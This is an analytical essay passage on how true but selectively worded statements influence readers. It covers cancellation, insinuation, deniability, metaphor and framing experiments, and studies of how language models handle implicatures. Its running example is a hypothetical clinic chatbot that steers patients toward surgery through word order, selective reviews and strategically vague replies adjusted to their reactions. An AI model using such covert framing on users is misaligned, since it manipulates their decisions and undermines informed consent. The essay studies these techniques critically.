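The second version could be true even if Mrs Smith did not topple the candle, for example if a waiter bumped the table. Some readers of that version may therefore have charged her less because they had less evidence that she caused the fire. A later experiment in the same article largely answers this objection. It described the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast, saying either that he tore her costume or that the costume tore. Participants who read that he tore it recommended fines about 53% higher, and the wording still made a difference among those who watched the video and could see who had done what.

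A similar finding about verbs failed to replicate. William Hart and Dolores Albarracín reported in 2011 that people saw more criminal intent in a shooting when the text described what the gunman "was doing" than when it described what he "did". Anita Eerland and colleagues coordinated 12 direct replications, published in 2016. The differences in judged intention ranged from zero to a small one in the opposite direction, whereas the original effect had been fairly large.

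The failure concerned a different cue, so it doesn't refute Loftus or Fausey and Boroditsky, but it shows that a plausible claim about grammar, backed by one striking experiment, can be wrong. The evidence is strongest for presuppositions that supply a detail the reader lacks, and for wording that settles who did what. The clinic's "but" rearranges two facts that the patient can see, without doing either of these things, and none of these experiments measured how much such a change would influence her.

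### Restricting what the reader thinks of

Didier Maillat and Steve Oswald use relevance theory to explain manipulation more generally. In *Constraining context*, they define it as a two-part process that confines the interpretation of an utterance to a limited background and keeps the reader from reaching other assumptions that would change her verdict. The writer can do this by making the preferred assumptions easier to think of or by making them seem better supported. Expert endorsements do some of both, and so does repetition, since people tend to find a statement more believable the more often they see it.

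*Defining Manipulative Discourse* (Maillat and Oswald, 2009) takes its main psychological evidence from the Moses illusion. When researchers ask, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", up to two thirds of people answer "two", though they know that the man with the ark was Noah. The paper suggests that people busy with a quiz question register Moses only as a biblical figure, which is enough to produce an answer. People spot the error more easily when the question names Richard Nixon instead. In related experiments, readers missed anomalies in a text even after being warned that it contained some, though they weren't told what kind to look for.

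The account covers cases in which the crucial statement is true and clear. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to a British minister, sent an email suggesting that it was a good day to bury bad news. She had in mind an announcement about councillors' expenses, which needed no misleading words because almost nobody would think about it while the attacks on New York filled the news. She intended people to form no view at all, so a test for false beliefs would miss this case.

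In the clinic example, the account draws attention to what the patient does not consider. "Recovery is slow, but the results last" makes time the obvious basis for comparison, and the operation looks sensible when a few bad weeks are weighed against years of benefit. The sentence does not prompt her to ask how often the operation fails or whether she could do without it.

Maillat and Oswald assume that manipulation normally involves a deliberate attempt to deceive, but their definition does not mention one. They accept that, under this definition, a sincere follower who repeats a cult's creed can manipulate others, because the words restrict the listener's thinking in the same way whoever says them. A language model that had learned a clinic's favourite phrases from brochures could also manipulate readers without anyone intending it.

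The definition risks covering too much. Every sentence brings some assumptions to mind ahead of others, even the receptionist's helpful remark about the car park. Maillat and Oswald reject defining manipulation as acting against the hearer's interests, partly because almost any utterance goes against some interest of hers, and their own definition faces a similar objection. Much therefore depends on whether the text keeps readers from considering alternatives. Even the Moses question doesn't do that to everyone, since a third or more of people notice the mistake in some experiments and others notice it but answer anyway. Blocking must come in degrees, and the definition doesn't specify how much is required for manipulation.

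### Accepting what one does not understand

Deigan describes what happens when a reader, unlike Maillat and Oswald's, doesn't understand the words. His example is Eben Byers, an American who hurt himself in a fall in 1928 and began taking Radithor, a tonic made of radium salts in water. Its promoters wrote that alpha rays set up "revitalizing forces" in the glands. Byers probably had only the vaguest idea what this meant, but he drank about 1,400 bottles, and the radium destroyed his jaw.

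A speaker stupefies a listener, in Deigan's sense, by making an assertion that the listener accepts without understanding. Byers lacked the concepts he needed, but sometimes a listener lacks only the words. A visitor to Ocracoke Island in North Carolina who hears that a cottage's "pizer is all whopperjawed" may just say "Oh, okay", although she would easily understand if told that the porch is crooked.

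Deigan presents this as a counterexample to the appealing theory that listeners always attend to a speaker's main point before they accept it. Byers accepted the promoters' main point but could not have attended to its content. The theory is a natural conclusion to draw from the work of Langton and Jason Stanley, another philosopher, who had drawn attention to how manipulative speech can put ideas into a conversation's background. For example, a speaker might say that the antivaccine movement goes back to a paper in *The Lancet*, "a respected medical journal", or that *The Lancet*, "which published" the paper the antivaccine movement goes back to, is a respected medical journal. Both sentences convey the same information, but each puts a different half in the background, where it is less likely to get scrutiny.

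The visitor accepts something more specific than that something is wrong with the cottage, even though she could not say what it is. Deigan supports this with a follow-up question. If she asks whether the cottage down the road has a whopperjawed pizer too, "Yes, its air conditioning is broken" is the wrong answer.

A claim that a reader accepts without understanding can then support one she does understand. Deigan explains the link as a conditional, such as "if Radithor produces these rays, it is good for you", which the speaker states or merely implies. The word "so" can supply this link by itself. If a clinic's assistant writes, "The procedure uses radial fascial anchoring, so the results last," the patient can see that the description is meant to support the conclusion, but she can't judge whether it does, even if the description is accurate.

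People understandably let this happen, because asking for an explanation takes time, reveals ignorance and may seem to challenge the speaker. Deigan cites a hospital patient, Mrs B., who agreed to take part in a medical study without understanding its technical parts because she did not want the doctor to think she was stupid. Some of these deterrents should be weaker with a chatbot, because users have less reason to be embarrassed. Stupefying is not always harmful. A patient can sensibly trust a good doctor's account of how a drug works, and students often have to accept a new idea provisionally before they can understand it.

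The two accounts imply different remedies.

| Change | What Maillat and Oswald's account implies | What Deigan's account implies |
|---|---|---|
| Replace technical terms with plain ones | Little effect if the same assumptions still come to mind | Large effect, because the reader can now assess the claim |
| Put the failure rate beside the claim | Large effect, because it brings a neglected consideration to mind | Little effect on whether she understands the claim |
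| Give the text to an expert | She may still miss something she knows, as with Moses and the ark | The jargon loses its power over her |
| Invite the reader to ask what the sentence means | Little protection, because she already understands it | Strong protection if she asks and gets a clear answer |

An experiment could separately vary whether a text uses plain wording and whether it states the failure rate, then test which affects readers' decisions more. Deigan's account predicts no problem with "Recovery is slow, but the results last", since the patient understands every word. If the sentence misdirects her anyway, Maillat and Oswald's explanation fits better, and plainer wording would not help. The sentence about fascial anchoring could mislead her in both ways. Explaining the term would let her assess the clinic's reason, but she might still not think to ask how often the procedure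 fails.

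## What cancellation shows and where it fails

Philosophers use a test called cancellation to distinguish implications that a speaker can easily withdraw from those that are harder to withdraw. A patient who has read only the three favourable reviews may think that most patients were pleased. If the assistant truthfully adds, "These are the three favourable reviews out of ten," she no longer has a reason to think so. The implication of "Recovery is slow, but the results last" is harder to withdraw. The assistant could add, "I do not mean that the results matter more than the recovery," but that sounds odd after a sentence that ends on the results, and the patient may still give them more weight. The test does not measure what a reader ends up believing.

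### Grice's test

Grice proposed cancellation as a test for conversational implicatures, which are implied claims that depend on the situation rather than on a particular word. An implicature that *p* is explicitly cancellable if a speaker can acceptably add "but not *p*" or "I do not mean to imply that *p*" to the words that carry it. It is contextually cancellable if the same words would not carry it in some other situations. Blome-Tillmann (2008), in *Conversational implicature and the cancellability test*, takes Grice to require that every conversational implicature be cancellable in both ways. Åkerman (2014), in *Infelicitous Cancellation*, suspects that Grice required only one or the other.

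The three reviews imply that most patients were pleased, and that implication passes both forms of the cancellation test. The assistant can add "but I do not mean to imply that most patients were pleased" without contradicting itself. And if the patient had asked what satisfied customers liked best, the same reviews would have implied nothing about the other customers.

*Conversational implicature* (Allott 2018) explains that hearers infer implicatures as the best explanation of why the speaker chose those words, rather than deducing them, and that new information can make another explanation better. Suppose Grice's passer-by tells the driver that there is a garage round the corner, "but it's closed". The linguist Bart Geurts points out that "cancel" is a misleading word for this, because the extra words stop the driver from ever inferring that the garage is open.

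The test is better at ruling implicatures out than at confirming them. Someone can say "He is in the grip of a vice, but I don't mean a bad habit" without contradiction, yet "bad habit" is one of the meanings of "vice", not an implicature. In her 2018 review of the debate, Julia Zakkou distinguishes critics who think the test gives wrong answers from those who think it is less informative than people had hoped. On the usual view, a meaning that passes the test might be a conversational implicature, and only further tests can establish whether it is.

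Failing the cancellation test does not always rule out that a claim is implied. In an example adapted from the philosopher Kent Bach, someone asks whether anybody has ever put the shot more than 24 metres and is told that Hannah has. The answer implies that somebody has, but the speaker could not add "though nobody has", because the implied claim also follows logically from the answer. Blome-Tillmann therefore restricts the test to claims that a speaker *merely* implies.

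### Disclaimers that backfire

Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that speakers cannot always cancel a conversational implicature explicitly. In his example, Alice is sprawling across two seats of a crowded train while Sarah stands. Sarah says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room for someone else, then adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious." The addition has the form Grice described, but it repeats the demand more rudely. Weiner notes that adding "I mean it" would not help, since Alice would hear that as sarcasm too.

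Blome-Tillmann concedes that this refutes the explicit test as Grice stated it, so he weakens the requirement. On his version, an implicature passes if the speaker can cancel it in some context where the words carry it, even if that is not the context she is in. His example for Sarah's remark is set on a spaceship, where she is secretly testing a beam strong enough to pin Alice to her seats. Sarah asks the same question over the intercom, and Alice, baffled, asks why she should move when nobody else wants to sit down. Sarah apologises, says she did not mean to imply that Alice should move, and explains that she was testing the beam.

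*Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* (2013) defends Grice differently, arguing that Sarah on the train is not trying to cancel anything. Kapogianni (2018), in *Ironic implicature strength and the test of explicit cancellability*, uses the test to compare how strong different ironic implicatures are. On this approach, the implicature of Sarah's remark is unusually hard to cancel, but it does not refute Grice.

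These replies may satisfy a theorist who wants to classify meanings, but they give a reader little help. The patient gains nothing from the fact that the clinic's implicature would be cancellable on a spaceship. If the clinic prints "We do not claim that these reviews are typical" under three glowing testimonials, she may attribute the line to modesty or to the clinic's lawyers. "Three out of ten" is harder to dismiss because it gives her a fact about the reviews, not just a remark about what the clinic meant.

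### Why "but" is hard to take back

A disclaimer can sound odd and still cancel an implication. Åkerman gives the example of someone who answers "Yes and no" when asked whether she is happy in her new job. This implies that she is happy in some respects and unhappy in others. If she adds that she does not mean to imply that, her answer sounds odd because she has successfully cancelled the implication and left only a contradiction.

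That explanation does not fit the clinic's sentence. Without whatever "but" suggests, the sentence still makes sense, since it states that recovery is slow and that the results last. The oddness seems to come from the word itself. Linguists call an implicature conventional when it comes with a particular word. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Types of implicatures and their diagnostics* gives the example "Even John likes this pizza." If the speaker then denies that John is picky, or that his liking it is surprising, the listener will wonder why the speaker said "even."

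According to Walczak, conventional implicatures cannot be cancelled without contradiction in Grice's framework, and Blome-Tillmann thinks they also fail his weakened test. "Contradiction" may be too strong for "but", since on Grice's view the word adds nothing to what the sentence states. Relevance theorists think the word encodes an instruction to the reader. If they are right, it is hard to cancel because "not *p*" denies a claim, and an instruction is not a claim. The patient has also already followed the instruction by the time she reaches the disclaimer.

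But some of what the clinic's sentence suggests is easier to cancel than the rest. The word "but" itself conveys the contrast between the two halves. It doesn't convey that the operation is worth having, so the assistant can withdraw that conclusion naturally: "Recovery is slow, but the results last. Even so, most people your age manage without surgery." The disclaimer about which fact matters more is awkward because it denies a comparison that the sentence suggests but never states. The clinic would do better to rewrite the sentence than to add a disclaimer.

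A writer can sometimes cancel a presupposition while denying the sentence that carries it, but not while asserting that sentence. For example, "The results don't last, because there aren't any" is consistent, but "The results last, although there may not be any" contradicts itself.

### Is covert influence whatever nobody can cancel?

These cases suggest a neat proposal, that covert influence is influence nobody can cancel because the writer never put forward anything to withdraw. Word order seems to fit, since placing the lasting results at the end makes no claim that the writer could withdraw by adding "I do not mean to imply that *p*."

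However, covert influence can still be cancellable. The clinic's selection of reviews works covertly, but it suggests an ordinary claim that the clinic could cancel in one sentence. Influence can also be open and impossible to cancel. If the clinic heads its page "Our case for surgery", the reader can see why the good news comes last, but the order still involves no claim that the clinic could take back. Plain assertions are also open and can't be cancelled.

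Covert influence can work even through a claim that the writer states outright. The jargon that Deigan describes persuades people who do not understand it, but its author has still asserted something and could retract it. In an example from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, a father tells his partner, where their daughter can hear, that Santa only comes if the children are asleep. The girl does not know that he said it for her to overhear, and he can reveal that purpose but not cancel it. This kind of concealment is central to D'Ambrosio's account in *A theory of manipulative speech*, where a manipulative speaker deliberately breaks two norms of conversation, cooperation and openness.

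The proposal also confuses what a speaker implies with what a hearer infers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. A patient might infer from a brochure's heavy paper that the clinic is expensive, even though nobody implied it. If there is nothing to cancel, the influence did not work through an implied claim, but the patient may or may not have noticed that influence.

### Insinuation and denial

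A speaker who cannot or will not cancel a suggestion may still be able to deny having made it. People rely on this when they insinuate. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes insinuation as communicating something "off-record", with the main point left unstated. For example, a driver who has just received a speeding ticket might ask the officer whether there is any way to settle this right now. If the officer objects, the driver can say he was only asking how to pay.

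A cancellation and a denial can use the same words, "I do not mean to imply that," but the philosopher Maciej Witek argues that they differ. A speaker cancels while saying something, to prevent a misunderstanding, and denies after somebody has challenged her, to escape responsibility. In his example of a denial, Sally remarks that she has seen John get off the bus near Maria's home three times in a week. Harry asks whether she means that John and Maria are having an affair. She answers that she implied no such thing, and that he was the one who said it.

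Theorists disagree about how someone can communicate a message and keep it off the record. Peter Strawson held that an insinuator wants the audience to suspect her intention but never quite recognise it, which suggests that insinuation is not really communication. Camp thinks the speaker does want the hearer to recognise the message, and also to recognise that it is off-record and that she is ready to deny it. Witek objects that this requires both people to have the ideas of deniability and off-record speech before anyone can insinuate anything. His own account places some insinuations between Strawson's view and Camp's. He uses Grice's example of an employee who is playing bridge against her boss and wants him to win, so she puts on a smile of pleasure whenever she has a good hand.

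1. He should believe that she has a good hand.
2. He should recognise that she wants him to believe this.
3. Recognising it should be his reason for believing it.
4. He should not realise that she wanted him to recognise it.

In ordinary communication the fourth intention would be the opposite, since speakers want their hearers to see that they are being told something. The employee lets his aim show but hides the fact that his smile is a message. Witek says an insinuator keeps this hidden by pretending not to care whether the hearer has caught on.

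Several researchers hold that a speaker can deny only what is cancellable. The clinic's sentence fits that claim fairly well. The manager could deny having meant that the results outweigh the recovery, because the sentence does not state this, but he could hardly deny having drawn a contrast.

A denial can also be plausible in different ways: it may fit another natural reading of the words, convince the hearer, or leave him unable to prove otherwise, and it may do one of these without the others. In MIT News' *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, Berstler argues that a denial can work even when it convinces nobody. In one example, an employee called Brad has let slip some company information. At the next meeting, Linda looks pointedly at him and says that "no one would ever dream of leaking information". Everyone knows what she means, but if anybody asks, she can say that she was speaking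 generally, and she will get away with it. According to Berstler, groups often keep a polite official conversation going alongside a hostile unofficial one, because an open accusation could start a fight that nobody wants. The denial keeps the accusation out of the official conversation, whatever people privately believe.

Linda knows what she means when she speaks, but in *Manipulative underspecification* (2025), D'Ambrosio describes speakers who leave their meaning open. They make several readings available, watch how the audience responds and then commit to whichever one suits them, as if they had meant it all along. He calls this pied piping. It gives speakers plausible deniability for the readings they drop and what he calls plausible assertability for the one they keep. They can use it to avoid conflict, create the appearance of agreement or gain status.

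Suppose the assistant writes, "The procedure makes a real difference to people's lives." If the patient sounds hopeful, its next message could explain that most people feel much better. If she sounds worried, it could explain that the difference includes a few hard months. Either message would look like a clarification. Cancellation fails on the first message because the assistant could disclaim any one reading and still fall back on another. D'Ambrosio models such exchanges by adding game theory to the usual picture of conversation, in which each remark updates a shared stock of assumptions. With pied piping, the audience cannot tell what the update is until later. He describes a deliberate strategy, but a language model could produce the same sequence without one, since it bases each reply on the conversation so far.

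### Beliefs that outlast their correction

Harry might accept Sally's denial and still believe in the affair. Psychologists have found that even a sincere and complete correction can leave a belief partly in place. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were told that they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that they had decided the scores in advance. Students told they had done well still rated their ability at the task more highly than those told they had done badly.

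Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert reported a similar effect in 1994. Their participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire, one of which said that a closet had held paint and gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as arson. The researchers took this to mean that people are reluctant to give up part of a story unless they have something to put in its place.

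If the same is true of implicatures, the wording of a correction matters. "I do not mean to imply that most patients were pleased" removes a belief without replacing it, while "These are the three favourable reviews out of ten" also tells the reader what to believe instead. The earlier calculation suggests how large the difference could be. A bare disclaimer might make the trusting reader only as suspicious as the wary one, who still leaned towards thinking that the clinic was good. Once she knows that only three of the ten reviews were favourable, she should be almost certain that the clinic is poor.

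Both experiments corrected false statements rather than misleading true ones, and did so after the belief had time to form. An immediate correction might work better, for the reason Geurts gives. But implicatures might be harder to correct than false statements if people are attached to conclusions they have reached themselves, as Reboul suggests. Neither experiment bears directly on the clinic's "but", which might give the patient a habit of thinking about the results first without creating a false belief that could be corrected.

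### How language models handle cancelled implicatures

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 271 short texts. In one, somebody asks whether they can help and is told, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This implies that they could help by buying the drinks. The line "Though they must have gotten around to it by now" cancels that implication.

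People used a seven-point scale to rate how likely the implied claim was, while the models judged it true or false. They counted as recognising an implicature if they treated the implied claim as more likely than not, and as recognising a cancellation if they rated the claim lower with the cancelling line than without it.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the implicature, exchanges written for research | 91% | 81% |
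| Recognise the implicature, real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% |
| Recognise the cancellation, real telephone conversations | 92% | 84% |
| Do both, exchanges written for research | 90% | 76% |
| Do both, real telephone conversations | 72% | 40% |

Models did as well as people on "some" implying "not all", but that result is weaker than it looks because two of them scored perfectly on those items without seeing the sentence that carried the implicature. They may have been relying on what is usually true. On the telephone conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its judgement after an irrelevant line 96% of the time, but was right only 32% of the time when the new line cancelled or strengthened the implicature. The method may exaggerate this failure, because the researchers estimated each of the model's probabilities from ten answers and could have missed a small change.

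The human scores suggest that people usually understand what a cancelling line is meant to do when they read it straight after the implicature, but they do not show that cancellation eliminates a belief. Even a slight fall in an item's average rating counted as a success. Different people rated each text with and without the cancelling line, so nobody formed a belief from a text and then had to revise it.

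*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) examines what happens when a speaker's implicit meanings keep turning out wrong. Models built structures from coloured blocks on instructions from two characters, Pia and Lisa, who both sometimes left out a colour or a number. The model could safely assume that Pia's new stack matched the last one, but for Lisa that assumption was wrong in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw the structure that the speaker had wanted.

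GPT-5.1 became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions by 0.6 points on a four-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5's confidence hardly changed. All three stayed confident about complete instructions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini thus treated Lisa much as Webber thinks a community can treat someone caught misleading.

The models did not act on their doubts. In a second version of the game, a correct structure added 10 points, a wrong one subtracted 10, and each question subtracted 5 but always got an accurate answer. Over Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, a builder would lose 40 points by always making the usual assumption but could gain 60 by always asking. With Pia, always making the assumption would gain 120 points and always asking only 60. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions. Gemini averaged 12 questions with Lisa and 11.75 with Pia, and Claude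 averaged 9.5 and 8.5.

People who had played the first version also sometimes typed questions, although nobody answered them. Among the 40 who asked at least one, questions came up in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. These figures can't be fairly compared with the models' because people faced no penalty for asking and the half who never asked are left out. The difference between Lisa and Pia does suggest that people can learn to distrust one particular speaker's implicit meanings. But they learned it by seeing the right answer after every attempt, and a patient who chooses an operation once gets no such practice.

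## What it means for a reader not to notice the influence

A reader can guard against a speaker's wording only if she has some idea that it is affecting her. There are three ways the clinic's patient could fail to notice the effect of "Recovery is slow, but the results last" on her judgement.

### The cue, its effect and its purpose

The reader may miss the cue itself. She reads the sentence for its facts and books a consultation. If someone then asked her which half of the sentence came last, or whether "but" or "and" joined the halves, she would have to guess.

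She may notice the cue but miss its effect. She might spot the "but", and even think the sentence sounds like a brochure, yet believe she is booking because of the before-and-after photographs. If the sentence had ended with the slow recovery, she would have waited another month.

She may also notice the effect but miss its purpose. She realises that the ending made her more hopeful and puts this down to tact, not knowing that the clinic told its assistant to end every answer with something that encourages people to book.

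Each failure needs a different remedy. Underlining the "but" would draw her attention to the cue, and showing her both versions of the sentence would give her some idea of its effect. To learn the purpose, she would need to see the clinic's instructions. She could also know the purpose without noticing the cue or its effect. If she assumes that any clinic's assistant is designed to get her to book, she can be wary in general, but she won't know which words to discount or by how much.

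None of these cases is subliminal. People do not consciously perceive a subliminal stimulus, usually because an experimenter flashes it for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with another image. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages during films, but later admitted that he had too little data to show anything. The clinic's "but" stays on the screen for as long as the patient likes, and she can point to it if asked. Doubts about subliminal advertising are therefore no reason to doubt that a visible word can influence her without her noticing the influence.

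### Asking people what influenced them

People are often poor judges of what influenced them, so asking readers may not reveal whether they noticed an influence. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

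Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what caused their judgements, so they offer whatever cause seems plausible. Outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same explanations as the people in it, so even a correct answer may be only a good guess.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the stocking experiment shows less than it seems to. Shoppers may have looked from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the earlier ones. In that case position mattered only by setting the order in which they looked, so the researchers had asked about the wrong cause, and a shopper who said she had compared the pairs and liked the last one best would have been roughly right.

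The patient also can't observe the effect of the clinic's "but", which is the difference between what she thinks now and what she would have thought after reading another version. She has read only one version, so she can only estimate the difference. Researchers can measure the average effect by randomly assigning people different versions, but they can't learn from this which individuals the wording swayed.

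Questions asked afterwards can also understate or overstate what a reader noticed. She may have noticed a word and forgotten it, or may not want to admit that it moved her. The question may also make her aware of the word for the first time, and she may then claim to have noticed it all along. Some studies do not test awareness at all. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, warn that AI answers often influence people without their being aware of it, but their two main measures track changes in belief, not what people noticed.

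### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known evidence that wording can influence readers without their noticing comes from experiments on metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and half that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The others mostly proposed social reform, such as better schools.

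This example shows what can happen when the wording changes but the figures stay the same. It is not a pure case of misleading with the truth, because "crime is a beast" is not literally true.

The researchers then asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 of them, or 3%, underlined the metaphor, and the vast majority chose the statistics. This isn't strong evidence that the students missed the metaphor's effect, because most of them may have been right. If the metaphor pushed nobody in the opposite direction, it changed the answers of only about 18 students in every 100, and the rest would have answered the same way without it. A student who knew that the metaphor had moved her slightly could also have underlined the murder figures, because the question asked only for the greatest influence. The gap between the groups is better evidence.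 It remained when the researchers left out the 15 students, so some of the students whom the metaphor swayed must not have named it.

In further experiments, a single metaphorical word was enough to influence people's answers, as in "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison." People who supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor gave much the same answers whichever word they had been given. When people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, the metaphor affected their choice if it opened the report but not if it closed it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that the metaphor shapes how readers take in what follows. The clinic's "but" is supposed to give more weight to what comes last, so the metaphor results don't necessarily apply to it.

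Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) acknowledge in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that citing statistics also makes people look objective, so they tested memory instead. After choosing from a list of policies, participants in two experiments tried to fill in the blank in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison." Just under half could. Those who remembered the metaphor chose a policy that matched it 54% of the time, and those who did not remember it chose a matching policy 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

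People's failure to recall the metaphor makes it less likely that they were using it deliberately and hiding the fact, but they may still have noticed it while reading. A reader might see "beast", think that the city should hunt the criminals down, choose more street patrols while still fully aware of the metaphor, and only later forget the word.

### Does the metaphor effect replicate?

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four follow-up experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. The researchers added a version that called crime a "problem", and they removed other phrases that might keep the metaphor going, such as "regain its strength", from half the texts. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. Reading about crime made people more supportive of enforcement,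 but whether the text called crime a beast, a virus or a problem made no difference. The last experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect.

The reply depended on how one of the five policies was classified. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) report that raters in 2011 scored neighbourhood watch programmes 59 on a scale where 100 meant pure enforcement, slightly closer to enforcement than to reform. In 2014 a new group of raters scored them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy as reform and pooled the original-text versions from the largest of the 2014 experiments with a new experiment of their own. With this change, 34.0% of those who had read "beast" chose enforcement first, compared with 29.6% of those who had read "virus". Under the old classification, the same data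 had shown an effect in the opposite direction.

A result that changes direction when researchers reclassify one answer is not very secure, even if they had a good reason to reclassify it. A second new experiment provides better evidence because it avoided this problem by offering only two choices, street patrols or school reform. Among its 521 participants, 61.0% of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". Again, whether people could recall the metaphor made no difference.

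The metaphor therefore probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiment suggested. The 2011 article claimed that a single metaphor could divide people more than party politics does, but in the two-option experiment the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, compared with 22 between Republicans and Democrats.

### When responding to the wording is good reasoning

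Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the most famous framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be (28%) |
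| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so both groups apparently faced the same choice. Many psychologists have concluded that the wording changed people's decisions without giving them any reason to decide differently.

*Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) challenges the assumption that a rational reader must treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. The paper argues that a rational reader need treat them alike only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that she can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Speakers do not choose their descriptions at random, so their choice of words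 can convey information that the words do not state. Experiments by McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and that listeners infer from the phrase that it was.

Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that an experimenter cannot convey a fact to a participant without choosing words for it. The participant therefore learns both the fact and how it was described. "The cup is half empty" and "the cup is half full" are logically equivalent, but "she said it was half empty" is not equivalent to "she said it was half full".

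The same reasoning could apply to the metaphors. An official who calls crime a virus may have seen evidence that it spreads from person to person, which would be a reason to try prevention.

The case for the leakage account is strongest for descriptions of a single proportion, such as ground beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rate the beef more highly when they read "lean", and on this account they do so because the word suggests that the beef is leaner than usual. Leong (2017) contrasts this with two accounts that treat the effect as a bias. In one, "lean" simply has pleasant associations. In the other, it leads people to think of the beef's good points before its bad ones, so they think of more good points overall.

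Sher and McKenzie say that the role of leaked information is less clear in the disease problem itself. David Mandel offered another defence of the participants in 2014, arguing that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble in the first wording and worse in the second. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when he added "exactly". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted when they tried to remove the ambiguity, so the dispute remains open.

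Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether people who are better at inferring what a text implies are more susceptible to framing. The sentence "Girls do just as well as boys at math" states that the sexes are equal but treats boys as the standard. Nearly 600 people read a report containing three sentences of this kind, with either girls or boys as the standard, and then said which sex was naturally better at maths. They also took a test about two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans. For example, if a journalist wrote that Balurians were just as good as Arigans at cooking, participants had to infer which people she privately thought superior. Those whose answer about maths followed the framing averaged 80% on this test, compared with 70% for the others. It seems that the framing worked partly because people understood what the wording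 implied.

This supports Sher and McKenzie's argument that responding to a frame can be reasonable, but it does not show that people notice themselves doing it. In an earlier study that Holmes and colleagues describe, participants adopted the stereotype that such sentences implied, yet rated the sentences as fairly egalitarian. A reader can make a sensible inference without noticing it, as she does when she takes "Could you return the form by Friday?" as a request.

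Holmes and colleagues also asked people which part of the report had influenced them most. Among those who did not name the sentences about equality, 77% said that boys were better when boys were the standard, and 35% when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%. Recognising the influence seemed to weaken it. But when the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, about whom participants had no stereotype, those who named the sentences were swayed about as much as the rest. Noticing may help only when people find something to object to. Holmes and colleagues accept that this evidence is indirect, because it relies on reasons people gave afterwards. Some people may also have named the sentences because they relied on their stated message, without noticing the influence.

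### When the writer chose the wording for its effect

Sher and McKenzie's defence depends on a link between what speakers say and what they know. A wording is evidence for a fact only if speakers are more likely to use it when the fact is true than when it is false. Someone who chooses words solely for their effect may use the same wording in either case.

Suppose the clinic can describe the same figure as "90% of patients have no complications" or "10% of patients have complications". The patient wonders whether complications are rarer here than elsewhere, and initially gives this a 50% probability. Suppose also that an ordinary writer would use the first wording 80% of the time if complications were rarer here and 40% of the time if they were not. After reading that wording, she should raise her probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

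Now suppose the clinic has tested both wordings, found that the cheerful one brought in more bookings, and instructed its assistant always to use it. The cheerful wording would then appear whether or not complications were rarer here, so the correct probability that they are rarer stays at 0.50. It would fall to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 0.44, if clinics with poor records always used the cheerful wording and clinics with good records used it only 80% of the time. A patient who assumes that an ordinary writer chose the words will still arrive at 0.67.

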